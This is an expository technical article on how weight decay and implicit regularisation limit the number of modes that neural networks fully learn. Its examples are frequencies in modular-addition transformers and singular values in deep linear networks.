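# Implicit regularisation in neural network training and how it limits the number of fully learned solutions

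## Regularisation, modular addition and what it means to learn a solution fully

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Large networks usually have more weights than the examples can determine, so many different settings of the weights fit the same data. Regularisation is anything that makes training favour some of these settings over others. Experimenters can add it deliberately, for instance by penalising large weights. Training favours some settings even when they add nothing, and researchers call this implicit regularisation.

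Small mathematical tasks are useful for studying such preferences because, for some of them, we can list every component, or mode, from which a network could build a solution. In a purely linear network, the modes are the singular directions of a matrix. In tasks built on finite groups, they are irreducible representations, which are indivisible ways of writing a group's elements as matrices. In addition modulo a fixed number, the standard example, they are frequencies. One mode is often enough to get every answer right, but trained networks tend to keep several, often only a handful and sometimes all of them.

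### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation is a penalty or shrinking step that the experimenter adds to training. Implicit regularisation is a preference that comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights using the slopes of the loss). Neyshabur (2017) explained in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that the training objective of an oversized network has many global minima. These all have the lowest possible training error, but many do badly on new data. The initial weights, the optimiser, the learning rate (the size of each step) and the stopping point determine which minimum training reaches.

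Explicit and implicit regularisation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay, the most familiar explicit regulariser, helps only by changing the course of training. They compared image classifiers that were trained with different learning rates but ended with the same training loss and the same overall weight size. The penalised loss was therefore identical, but the test errors differed, so the value of the penalty cannot explain the difference. Their evidence comes from image and language models and does not settle the question for arithmetic tasks. It does mean that when more weight decay leaves fewer modes, there are two possible explanations. Weak modes may have added more to the penalty than they took off the training loss, or the penalty may have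 changed the course of training.

### L2 penalties, weight decay and Adam

Let θ stand for a weight, g for the slope (gradient) of the loss with respect to that weight, and η for the learning rate. An L2 penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so plain gradient descent takes the step

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

Weight decay gets its name from the right-hand form, in which every step shrinks the weight by the small fraction ηλ and then applies the ordinary update. Under plain gradient descent, penalising the weights and shrinking them are the same operation. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two already differ under momentum, where the optimiser follows a running average of past gradients.

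Under Adam, the optimiser in most of the experiments on modular addition, the difference is larger. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m̂ of the gradient and v̂ of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with habitually large gradients thus has its steps scaled down. If the experimenter puts the L2 penalty into the loss, λθ becomes part of the gradient and goes through the same division. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out the consequence: weights with large typical gradients shrink proportionally less than the others. They also proved that for an optimiser that rescales different weights differently, no L2 coefficient reproduces true decay. Their remedy, AdamW, computes both averages from the loss gradient alone and shrinks the weight in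 a separate term:

θ ← θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ.

If two weights are equal in size but one has gradients a hundred times larger, Adam with a small L2 penalty pulls that weight towards zero about a hundredth as strongly as the other. AdamW shrinks both by the same percentage. Loshchilov and Hutter also complained that common software offered the L2 version under the name "weight decay". This makes it hard to know which method some older experiments used.

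Conventions for λ vary as well. Loshchilov and Hutter kept the decay separate from the learning rate, while the formula above multiplies the two, as does *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Only the multiplied form makes sense of the values used in this field. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. Multiplying the two means that each step removes 0.1% of the weights, whereas a decay of 1 on its own would erase them entirely at every step. At 0.1% per step, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves about every 690 steps and is practically zero after the experiment's 40,000 steps, so under AdamW a mode lasts only as long as the loss gradient keeps replenishing it.

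### Modular addition and grokking

In modular addition, the network's task is to predict the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. With p = 23, the inputs 9 and 17 sum to 26, so the answer is 3. Each input runs from 0 to p − 1, so the complete table has p² entries, or 529 for p = 23 and 12,769 for p = 113. Experimenters usually encode each number as a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 is next to 6. The network gives each of the p possible answers a score and predicts the one with the highest score.

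Usually, a random part of the table serves as training data and the rest as test data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to a Sudoku because the network has to fill in the blanks. Some later work trains on the whole table. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, ran their main experiments on all 529 pairs for p = 23 because this made training steadier and the weights easier to interpret. They used a split only to study generalisation.

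Power and colleagues found that a network could fit its training pairs early and start to answer unseen pairs correctly only much later. They named this grokking. Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely moved before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They left weight decay out of that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In a separate comparison on permutations of five objects, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise with weight decay as with most other interventions.

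Experiments disagree on whether grokking requires explicit regularisation. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained it in a two-layer network with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regulariser; adding regularisation or an adaptive optimiser made it happen sooner and with less data. Nanda and colleagues report that their transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser. The loss function may explain part of the difference. Nanda and colleagues used cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the scores of correct answers rise further above the others. Once a network gets every training example right, larger weights reduce this loss further, and without decay the weights can grow indefinitely. Training length may explain another part, since Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps, well short of the point where the unregularised run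 of Power and colleagues began to improve.

Overall weight size does seem to matter. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss. Plotted against the weight norm, training loss typically looks like an L and test loss like a U. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Work by He and colleagues likewise describes grokking as a competition between loss minimisation and weight decay.

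### The frequency solution

By taking their trained transformer apart, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. The method turns addition into rotation.

1. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and place each input a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. In practice this means storing the cosine and the sine of that angle.
2. Combine the two inputs with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for the sine. The result is the position of a + b on the same circle.
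3. Rotate back by the angle of each candidate answer c. The score for c is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p and the cosine is 1, its maximum. The rest of the argument depends on a fact that Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) state in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*: when p is prime, only the right answer reaches this maximum, for *any* k other than zero. A wrong answer could tie only if k times its error were a multiple of p. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, and p divides neither k nor the error. This can fail when p is composite. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 3, for example, the circle has only four positions, and 3, 7 and 11 share one of them.

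The frequencies k and p − k run round the circle in opposite directions but give the same cosine, so they count as one. For odd p, there are therefore (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, which is 11 for p = 23, 29 for p = 59 and 56 for p = 113. A network can use any one of them or add several together. If it adds several, the score for c is a sum of cosine terms, each with its own amplitude.

Simpler networks reach the same scores in a different way. Gromov gave explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron adds a cosine wave in a to a cosine wave in b, and squaring the sum produces a wave in a + b, along with other terms. Those other terms cancel across many neurons if each input wave starts at a random point in its cycle (its phase) and the phase of each neuron's output wave equals the sum of its two input phases.

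Adding neurons to this construction makes the cancellation cleaner without adding new frequencies. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built such networks by hand for p = 97 and measured the effect of width. With squaring neurons, accuracy was 95.6% at 64 neurons and 99.97% at 128. With the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, accuracy was 74.8% at 128 neurons and 97.9% at 256. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks with p an odd prime, any prescribed list of nonzero frequencies and suitably matched random phases, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the network gets wider. The list may repeat a single frequency, so neither the arithmetic nor the architecture requires a sufficiently wide network to learn a second one.

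### Why more than one frequency helps

A network's margin on an example is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. When the margin is positive but small, the network is correct but fragile. Morwani and colleagues define the margin of a whole dataset as the smallest margin over all its examples. Doubling every score also doubles the margin, so a fair comparison has to hold the scale constant.

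If p = 23 and the amplitudes of the cosine terms add up to 1, the right answer always scores exactly 1. With the single frequency k = 1, the wrong answers next to the right one score cos(2π/23) = 0.963, so the margin is 0.037. Every other single frequency gives the same margin, though the closest wrong answers differ. For k = 5 they are 9 steps away, because 5 × 9 = 45 is one short of 46, a multiple of 23. The margin shrinks as p grows, to 0.0057 for p = 59 and 0.0015 for p = 113.

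The wrong answers that score highly differ between frequencies, so adding a second frequency can lower the scores of wrong answers that the first rates highly. A neighbouring answer scores 0.963 under k = 1 but only 0.203 under k = 5, an average of 0.583.

| Frequencies, in equal shares | Margin | Closest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 1 step away |
| 1 and 2 | 0.091 | 1 step away |
| 1 and 5 | 0.417 | 1 step away |
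| 1, 5 and 8 | 0.644 | 3 steps away |
| all eleven | 1.045 | all tied |

The margin depends heavily on which frequencies are paired. Frequencies 1 and 2 make a poor pair because the same wrong answers score close to the correct one at both, while no equally weighted pair has a larger margin than 1 and 5. With all eleven frequencies equally weighted, the cosines add up to −1/2 for every wrong answer, so each wrong answer scores −1/22 and the margin is 1 + 1/22. No mixture can have a larger margin. Each cosine wave sums to zero over the 23 candidates and the correct answer scores 1, so the 22 wrong answers must average −1/22, and the highest-scoring one cannot fall below that average.

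A network could make up for a poor mixture of frequencies with larger amplitudes. To reach a margin of 10, it would need a total amplitude of about 270 with one frequency, 24 with the pair 1 and 5, and just under 10 with all eleven. Larger amplitudes need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. By this reasoning, regularised networks should use every available frequency.

Morwani and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with squaring neurons. As an explicit penalty shrinks towards zero, the best solutions of the penalised problem approach the largest margin possible for a given weight norm. If the hidden layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution contains all the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates this result with each frequency appearing in at least one neuron.

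The proof depends on an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes. A squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so under this norm the penalty for a given amplitude is the same however the network distributes it among neurons. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which favours concentrating amplitude in fewer neurons. For example, doubling a single neuron's weights gives eight times the output and multiplies the sum of squares by four, while getting the same output from eight copies of the neuron multiplies the sum by eight. The theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay. It also concerns the best possible solution, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find.

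Trained networks differ in how many frequencies they use. The two-layer network of He and colleagues keeps all 11 frequencies for p = 23, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues relies on five of 56. More frequencies would widen the margin, but the table suggests that using only a few reduces it less than one might expect, since three well-chosen frequencies already give over 60% of the largest margin. This does not explain why many networks settle on a small number.

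### Three ways to count

We need a test to say that a network "has" five frequencies. Three tests are in common use, and they can give different counts for the same network.

**Strength in the weights.** This test uses a Fourier transform to split the weights attached to the p inputs into waves, then counts the frequencies whose strength is clearly above zero. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks frequencies for p = 31 by their summed power in the first layer, which requires no data. A mode that passes such a test at the end of training is a surviving mode. The test cannot detect whether later layers use the frequency. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the input weights contained six frequencies of non-negligible strength, but the later layers used only five to any significant degree.

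One can fit the network's output scores with a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) and measure how much of their variance each frequency k explains. Nanda and colleagues explained 95% of the variance with five frequencies. When they replaced the real scores with the fitted sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the fit left out was mostly noise.

**Effect of ablation.** Ablation means removing one component of a trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the output scores, one at a time. The loss rose significantly for each of the five key frequencies and for none of the others. *Grokking Can Be Steered* combines ablation with the ranking by weights. It keeps or removes the strongest frequencies and compares the resulting test accuracy with the average from doing the same to randomly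 drawn frequencies, using 20 draws per network.

Ablation comes closest to testing whether a network uses a frequency, but the result depends on what one measures afterwards. In the ideal network for p = 23, which has all eleven frequencies in equal shares, removing any one of them lowers the margin from 1.045 to 0.864 but leaves every answer correct. Counting the frequencies whose removal reduces accuracy would therefore give zero, while counting those whose removal raises the loss would give eleven, because the loss depends on the size of the margin.

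In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the frequency solution formed between roughly steps 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. During that period, removing the key frequencies increasingly worsened performance on the *training* pairs, so the network was already using them, alongside memorised answers that still hurt its performance on unseen pairs.

A reasonable working definition of a fully learned mode is a surviving mode that is present in both the input and the output weights and demonstrably contributes to the correct answer. Papers differ in which of these conditions they check. The contribution needs its own check because a network can have matching modes in its weights and still answer wrongly. Swaroop trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing a share of the training labels with wrong ones. At a noise level of 30%, the final networks got 0.40% of the validation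 pairs right, below the 1% expected from guessing. Their weights still contained strongly periodic neurons, though fewer than in networks trained on clean labels. The input and output frequencies of these neurons matched, and their phases obeyed the sum rule almost exactly. Swaroop then extracted each neuron's dominant frequency and phases and used them to replace the trained weights with ideal square waves at the input and cosines at the output. Average accuracy rose to 95.8%. He ran the same procedure on random weights as a control and concluded that the procedure itself does not produce the effect.

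The experiment comes from a single-author preprint, though the result held on average over 15 random starts. It shows that the trained weights contained the ingredients of the solution. However, the replacement also gave all neurons equal strength and deleted everything that did not fit a clean wave, so the repaired network differs from the trained one. In the trained network, the frequencies had survived on both the input and the output side but did not produce correct answers on unseen pairs. A count based on weights alone would have treated them the same as the frequencies of a network that generalises perfectly.

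## Linear networks, where the surviving modes can be calculated

A linear network only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. With two layers, W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x, so the network is equivalent to the single matrix W₂W₁. Such a network cannot do modular addition, but we can calculate how strong each of its modes becomes, with and without weight decay.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into modes. Each mode takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by the mode's strength, called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so the number of surviving modes in a linear network is the rank of the product of its weight matrices.

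### The equation for a single mode

Suppose the network has to reproduce a target matrix, and one mode of the target has strength σ. Let a be the weight that the first layer gives to this mode and b the weight that the second layer gives it. The network's version of the mode then has strength s = ab and contributes ½(σ − ab)² to the loss. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the two weights at the rates

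da/dt = b(σ − ab) and db/dt = a(σ − ab),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. By the product rule, s changes at the rate (a² + b²)(σ − s). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, a² + b² is 2s, and

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They also assumed that the small starting weights already line up with the target's modes, so the modes do not affect one another. Training normally starts from random weights, and the modes interfere at first, but the formula was still a reasonable approximation in simulations with 32 input patterns. A network with nonlinear (tanh) neurons followed similar curves, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task.

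While s is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2σ, so the target's stronger modes grow faster. A mode that starts at s₀ reaches half its target at t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). The table shows three modes that start at s₀ = 0.001.

| Target σ | Half-learned at t | Strength at t = 2 | Strength at t = 6 | Strength at t = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
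| 0.2 | 13.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

An experimenter would count one mode after stopping at t = 2 and two after stopping at t = 6. The weakest mode is easy to miss on a loss curve because it accounts for only 0.4% of the initial loss. But without a penalty, every mode with σ above zero eventually reaches its target, so only the stopping time limits how many modes the network learns.

Smaller starting weights spread the modes' learning times further apart. From s₀ = 0.000001, the modes are half learned at times of about 2.5, 6.9 and 30.5. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) used the same equation to show that, as the starting weights approach zero, each mode stays near zero until a time proportional to 1/σ and then switches on abruptly. At almost any stopping time, each mode is therefore either fully learned or absent.

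The architecture can permanently limit how many modes a network learns. The rank of the product of the weight matrices cannot exceed the number of neurons in the hidden layer, so a network with fewer hidden neurons than the target has modes cannot learn them all. Saxe and colleagues note that the only stable outcome is then the one that keeps the strongest modes. In the rest of this section, the hidden layers are wide enough for every mode.

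### Weight decay subtracts a fixed amount from every mode

Now add the L2 penalty λ(a² + b²)/2, which under plain gradient descent is the same as weight decay. As *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows for linear networks of any depth, the penalty contributes one extra term to the rate of change, proportional to the weights themselves. Here the rates become b(σ − ab) − λa and a(σ − ab) − λb, and the equation for the mode becomes

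ds/dt = 2s(σ − λ − s).

This is the old equation with σ − λ in place of σ. If σ is larger than λ, the mode ends at σ − λ. If σ is smaller, s shrinks to zero, and longer training doesn't change this. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. With λ = 0.5, the three modes from the table end at 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The two surviving modes also take longer to grow, reaching half their final strength at about t = 1.6 and t = 6.2.

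Weight decay makes it safer to assume that a and b are equal, because it shrinks the difference a² − b² in proportion to e^(−2λt). Without weight decay, the difference stays at its initial value throughout training.

We can also derive the threshold without following the training. For a given strength s = ab, the penalty is smallest when a = b, and it then equals λs. We therefore need only minimise ½(σ − s)² + λs. Increasing s from zero initially lowers the error at the rate σ and raises the penalty at the rate λ, so the minimum includes the mode only if σ exceeds λ. Summed over all the modes, the penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values, which is called the nuclear norm. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) gives this norm as the measure that weight decay induces in a two-layer linear network.

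The threshold exists because each mode is a product of two weights. If a single layer learned the mode with one weight s, the penalty would be λs²/2, which has zero slope at s = 0, and the mode would end at σ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, the three strengths would be 2, 0.67 and 0.13, so every mode would shrink by a third and none would disappear. Weight decay can therefore remove modes from a linear network only if the network has at least two layers.

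Weight decay also reduces the network's response to input directions that are absent from the training data. The loss gives the first layer no gradient along these directions, so its initial weights there would not change without weight decay. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under weight decay, this response shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

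Weight decay, an L2 penalty on the weights, also makes a count of modes from one layer's weights more reliable. Without the penalty, we could multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse and leave the product unchanged, so the separate layers need not show the modes. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) studies linear networks that reproduce their own input through a narrower hidden layer. Unpenalised networks learn the space spanned by the strongest directions in the data, but not the directions themselves. With an L2 penalty, those directions appear as singular vectors of the output layer.

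### Three or more layers

With L layers, a mode's strength is a product of L weights. The cheapest way to make strength s is to use L equal weights of size s^(1/L), whose squares add up to

L·s^(2/L).

For L = 2, the penalty on a mode of strength s is 2s, so one mode of strength 2 has the same penalty as two modes of strength 1. For L = 3, the penalty is 4.8 for the single strong mode and 6 for the two weaker ones together. For L = 4, the penalties are 5.7 and 8. With three or more layers, weight decay therefore favours putting the same total strength into fewer modes. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) shows that for very deep networks the penalty on a matrix is close to L times its rank, so it depends almost entirely on the number of modes.

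If all L weights start equal, the mode follows

ds/dt = L·s^(2 − 2/L)·(σ − s − λ·s^(2/L − 1)).

For L = 2, the last term in the brackets is λ. For L = 3, it is λ divided by the cube root of s, which becomes very large when s is small. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) derives the corresponding shrinkage term for a penalty on the end-to-end matrix and also concludes that the penalty shrinks weak modes most strongly.

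This changes the outcome of the worked example. With three layers, λ = 0.5 and a starting strength of s = 0.001, the last term is 5, which is more than any of the three targets, so all three modes shrink to zero. The strongest mode would have to start above about 0.0047 to grow, and it would then settle at 2.64. The mode with σ = 1 cannot grow from any starting strength, because no value of s makes the bracket positive.

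| Target σ | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.64 or 0, depending on the start |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Modes kept | 3 | 2 | 1 or 0 |

In the two-layer network, weight decay removes a mode only if keeping it would add more to the penalty than it takes off the training loss. In the three-layer network, training from small weights drops the strongest mode even though keeping it would give a lower penalised loss (1.5 with the mode at 2.64, against 4.5 without it). The initial weights determine whether the mode survives, as they also do in one of the modular addition experiments, where some of the training labels are wrong.

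The way modes disappear also depends on the number of hidden layers. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) calculated the stable states of linear networks at different penalty strengths. As the penalty increases, the network loses one singular direction after another, in an order that the data determine. The strength of each direction falls smoothly to zero in networks with one hidden layer, but drops abruptly in those with more.

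A mode with σ = 1 illustrates the jump. In a two-layer network, its strength is 1 − λ, which reaches zero gradually at λ = 1. In a three-layer network, its strength is still 0.5 at λ = 0.40, the point beyond which dropping the mode gives the lower penalised loss. A network that has already learned the mode can keep it until λ = 0.47, where its strength is 0.25, and then loses it. Between these two values, and below them if the weights start small enough, the number of surviving modes depends on the network's history. Ladewig and colleagues support their calculations with simulations, but they say they have only partial, numerical evidence that nonlinear networks behave similarly.

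### Matrices with missing entries

So far the data have specified the whole target, so only one matrix fits it exactly. When several matrices fit the data, implicit regularisation has more influence on which one the network learns. This happens in matrix completion, where the network is trained on some entries of an unknown matrix and has to fill in the others. Researchers call the two-layer version matrix factorisation, because the network represents its answer as a product of two matrices.

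In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) trained a factorised model on 300 random measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2. The factorisation allowed all 50 modes, there was no penalty, and training ran to convergence. Even so, gradient descent with small initial weights and small steps recovered the matrix well. With only 25 measurements, recovery was impossible, but the solutions still had a low nuclear norm.

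They conjectured that, as the initial weights and the step size shrink towards zero, gradient descent converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. If the conjecture held in general, training a two-layer network from tiny weights without a penalty would favour the same solution as training it with extremely weak weight decay.

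In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that trained matrix factorisations do not always minimise the nuclear norm. They completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 using factorisations with two, three and four layers. When many entries were visible, networks of every depth found the right matrix, which also had the smallest nuclear norm. When few were visible, the trained networks had a larger nuclear norm than the smallest-norm solution but a lower effective rank, a smoothed version of rank that counts a very weak mode as only a small fraction of a mode. Networks with three or four layers had a lower effective rank than those with two and filled in the missing entries more accurately.

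Arora and colleagues attributed the effect of depth to how fast modes grow. In a network with N layers, a mode of strength s grows at a speed proportional to s^(2 − 2/N) for a given slope of the loss. At the same slope, modes of strength 1 and 0.01 therefore grow equally fast in a one-layer network, but the stronger mode grows 100 times faster with two layers and about 460 times faster with three.

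Arora and colleagues showed that training deep networks by gradient descent without a penalty does not minimise the L·s^(2/L) cost that weight decay imposes. For commuting measurements, they proved that factorisations of any depth lead to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and they constructed cases where this solution is not even a local minimum of the costs associated with greater depth.

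### Whether a norm can describe the preference

The nuclear norm is one of many norms, which are measures of a matrix's size. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem on which unpenalised training can make every norm grow without limit. The task is to complete a 2 × 2 matrix whose top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, whose bottom-right entry is 0, and whose top-left entry, x, is unknown.

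The two singular values multiply to 1 for every x, so every exact solution has rank 2. At x = 0 both are 1, and at x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so a large x leaves one strong mode and one very weak mode. A small norm requires a moderate x, but a small effective rank requires a very large one.

The argument uses the determinant, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. An exact solution has determinant −1. Razin and Cohen showed that the determinant of the learned matrix keeps its initial sign throughout training, and for common random initialisations this sign is positive half the time. When it is positive, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the other two, which approaches 1. Since the bottom-right entry approaches 0, x has to grow towards infinity. The norms also grow towards infinity, while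 the effective rank falls towards 1. Making the initial weights smaller does not prevent this, because it leaves the sign of the determinant unchanged.

On this problem, explicit and implicit regularisation favour different solutions. Among the exact solutions, the weight-decay penalty is lowest at x = 0 for every depth of two or more layers, and that solution has two equally strong modes. Training without a penalty can drive the network towards a single mode. Favouring small weights usually also favours few modes, but it does not do so here.

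The effect in this example weakens as the known entry moves away from 0, and the proof covers only starting points with a positive determinant. Razin and Cohen also acknowledged that the example does not strictly contradict the nuclear-norm conjecture, which applies only when training converges to an exact fit. Li and colleagues later constructed a counterexample to the conjecture itself and proposed an alternative description. They argue that two-layer factorisation from vanishingly small weights behaves like a step-by-step search they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. The search first finds a stationary point with a single mode. If adding another mode would lower the loss, the search adds a tiny amount of the one that lowers it fastest and trains again, repeating until no addition helps. Their proof needs some technical assumptions, and for three or more layers it covers only the early part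 of training.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias* thus describes the bias with a rule about rank instead of a norm, and Razin and Cohen also suggested that rank is the more useful measure. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly states that norms may be insufficient, but that the results against them do not rule out rank minimisation. However, the greedy search is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible rank.

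The greedy account also explains why the stopping time was the only limit in the first example. When a target with three modes is fully specified, the network can keep improving its fit until it has learned all three. When entries are missing, two modes may be enough to fit the observed entries, and the search then ends. Unpenalised training can therefore leave out modes that the data do not require, while weight decay can remove even required modes, such as the one with σ = 0.2.

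### Weight decay and rank in larger networks

Researchers have recently studied how far this extends to networks that nobody can solve by hand. For deep linear networks with a low-rank target, *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) reports that sufficiently small initial weights, greater depth and weight decay all help drive a large share of the singular values to zero. Because the target has few modes, this result concerns the removal of superfluous ones.

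*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks. It uses the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank, averaged over the layers, falls as weight decay increases. In the experiments, this happened even in shallow networks that misclassified many examples, so a low stable rank is not evidence that a network has learned its task well.

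Transformer language models offer a closer parallel to the two-layer equation, because their attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on the others, depend on the product of two trained matrices, the query and key matrices. Weight decay on these matrices should therefore act on the singular values of their product. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measured the rank of this product after pretraining with different amounts of decay. More decay always meant a lower rank, but the product was close to full rank at the usual setting of 0.1, and only a setting of 1.0 cut the rank roughly in half. This trend agrees with the soft threshold, but the formula cannot predict the numbers because attention is nonlinear and its modes do not train independently of the rest of the model.

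## A transformer and a recurrent network on modular addition

No equation gives the strength of each mode in a transformer, so Nanda and colleagues had to look for the surviving frequencies in the trained network. They then traced those frequencies back through training to find out when each one appeared and what effect weight decay had at the time.

### The transformer and its five frequencies

A transformer processes a sequence of symbols and uses attention heads to carry information between positions. This one-layer network took the sequence a, b and an equals sign, and gave its answer at the equals sign. An embedding matrix turned each number into 128 values, four attention heads combined the values for a and b, and 512 ReLU neurons processed the result. Two more matrices converted the neurons' activity into 113 scores.

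Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table, about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs, and used the full training set in every step. They optimised with AdamW at a weight decay of 1 and ran this setup from five random seeds. Every run memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 steps, and the main run generalised after about 10,000.

They looked for frequencies at both the input and output ends of the network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier account of the same work, lists the six frequencies in the main run's embedding as 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

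Nanda and colleagues multiplied the last two matrices to get a single matrix from neurons to output scores, then took its Fourier transform along the 113 possible answers. This gives each frequency two directions in the space of neuron activity, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Only frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 had directions of significant size. These ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm, so its rank was about 10, out of a possible 113. Frequency 31 had survived in the embedding, but the output did not use it, so it was not fully learned.

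Different groups of neurons responded to different frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in activity. For example, 44 neurons responded mainly to frequency 14, and their output weights consisted almost entirely of that frequency. Along each of the ten output directions, the neurons' combined activity closely followed the cosine or sine of 2πk(a + b)/p. The online notes *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model* point out that this shows a + b is available by the end of the network, but not how the neurons compute it.

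### What removing frequencies did to the loss

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten key directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without its key frequencies. The other four seeds behaved similarly, with losses between 6.5 and 11 without their key frequencies and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with only their key frequencies.

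The margins help explain why losing one frequency matters. Weighted equally, frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 give a margin of 0.48, compared with 0.0015 for any single frequency and 1.009 for all 56. Removing any one of the five would reduce the margin to between 0.15 and 0.29. Every answer would still be right, but the loss would be higher. The trained network did not weight its frequencies equally, so these figures are only a guide.

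### How many frequencies other runs kept

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on many other transformers. The table gives the number of key frequencies in each transformer that they trained with weight decay and analysed this way.

| Setup | Available | Key frequencies in each run |
|---|---|---|
| p = 113, 30% of pairs, five seeds | 56 | 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 |
| p = 113, 40% to 90% of pairs in steps of 10% | 56 | 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 4 |
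| Two-layer transformer, five runs | 56 | 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 |
| p = 109, five runs | 54 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 |
| p = 53, weight decay 5, five runs | 26 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

The counts do not rise or fall steadily with the amount of training data, but with one listed run per fraction, a weak trend would be hard to detect. The lowest count, two key frequencies in the run with 80% of the pairs, is also the least certain, because those frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in the scores. The key frequencies in the other runs of that row explained at least 91%. The network may have used weaker frequencies that the count left out.

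The frequencies that survive also vary between seeds. Of the four other seeds at p = 113, one shared key frequency 42 with the main run, one shared 52, and two shared none. As far as Nanda and Lieberum could tell, both the choice and the number of frequencies were arbitrary.

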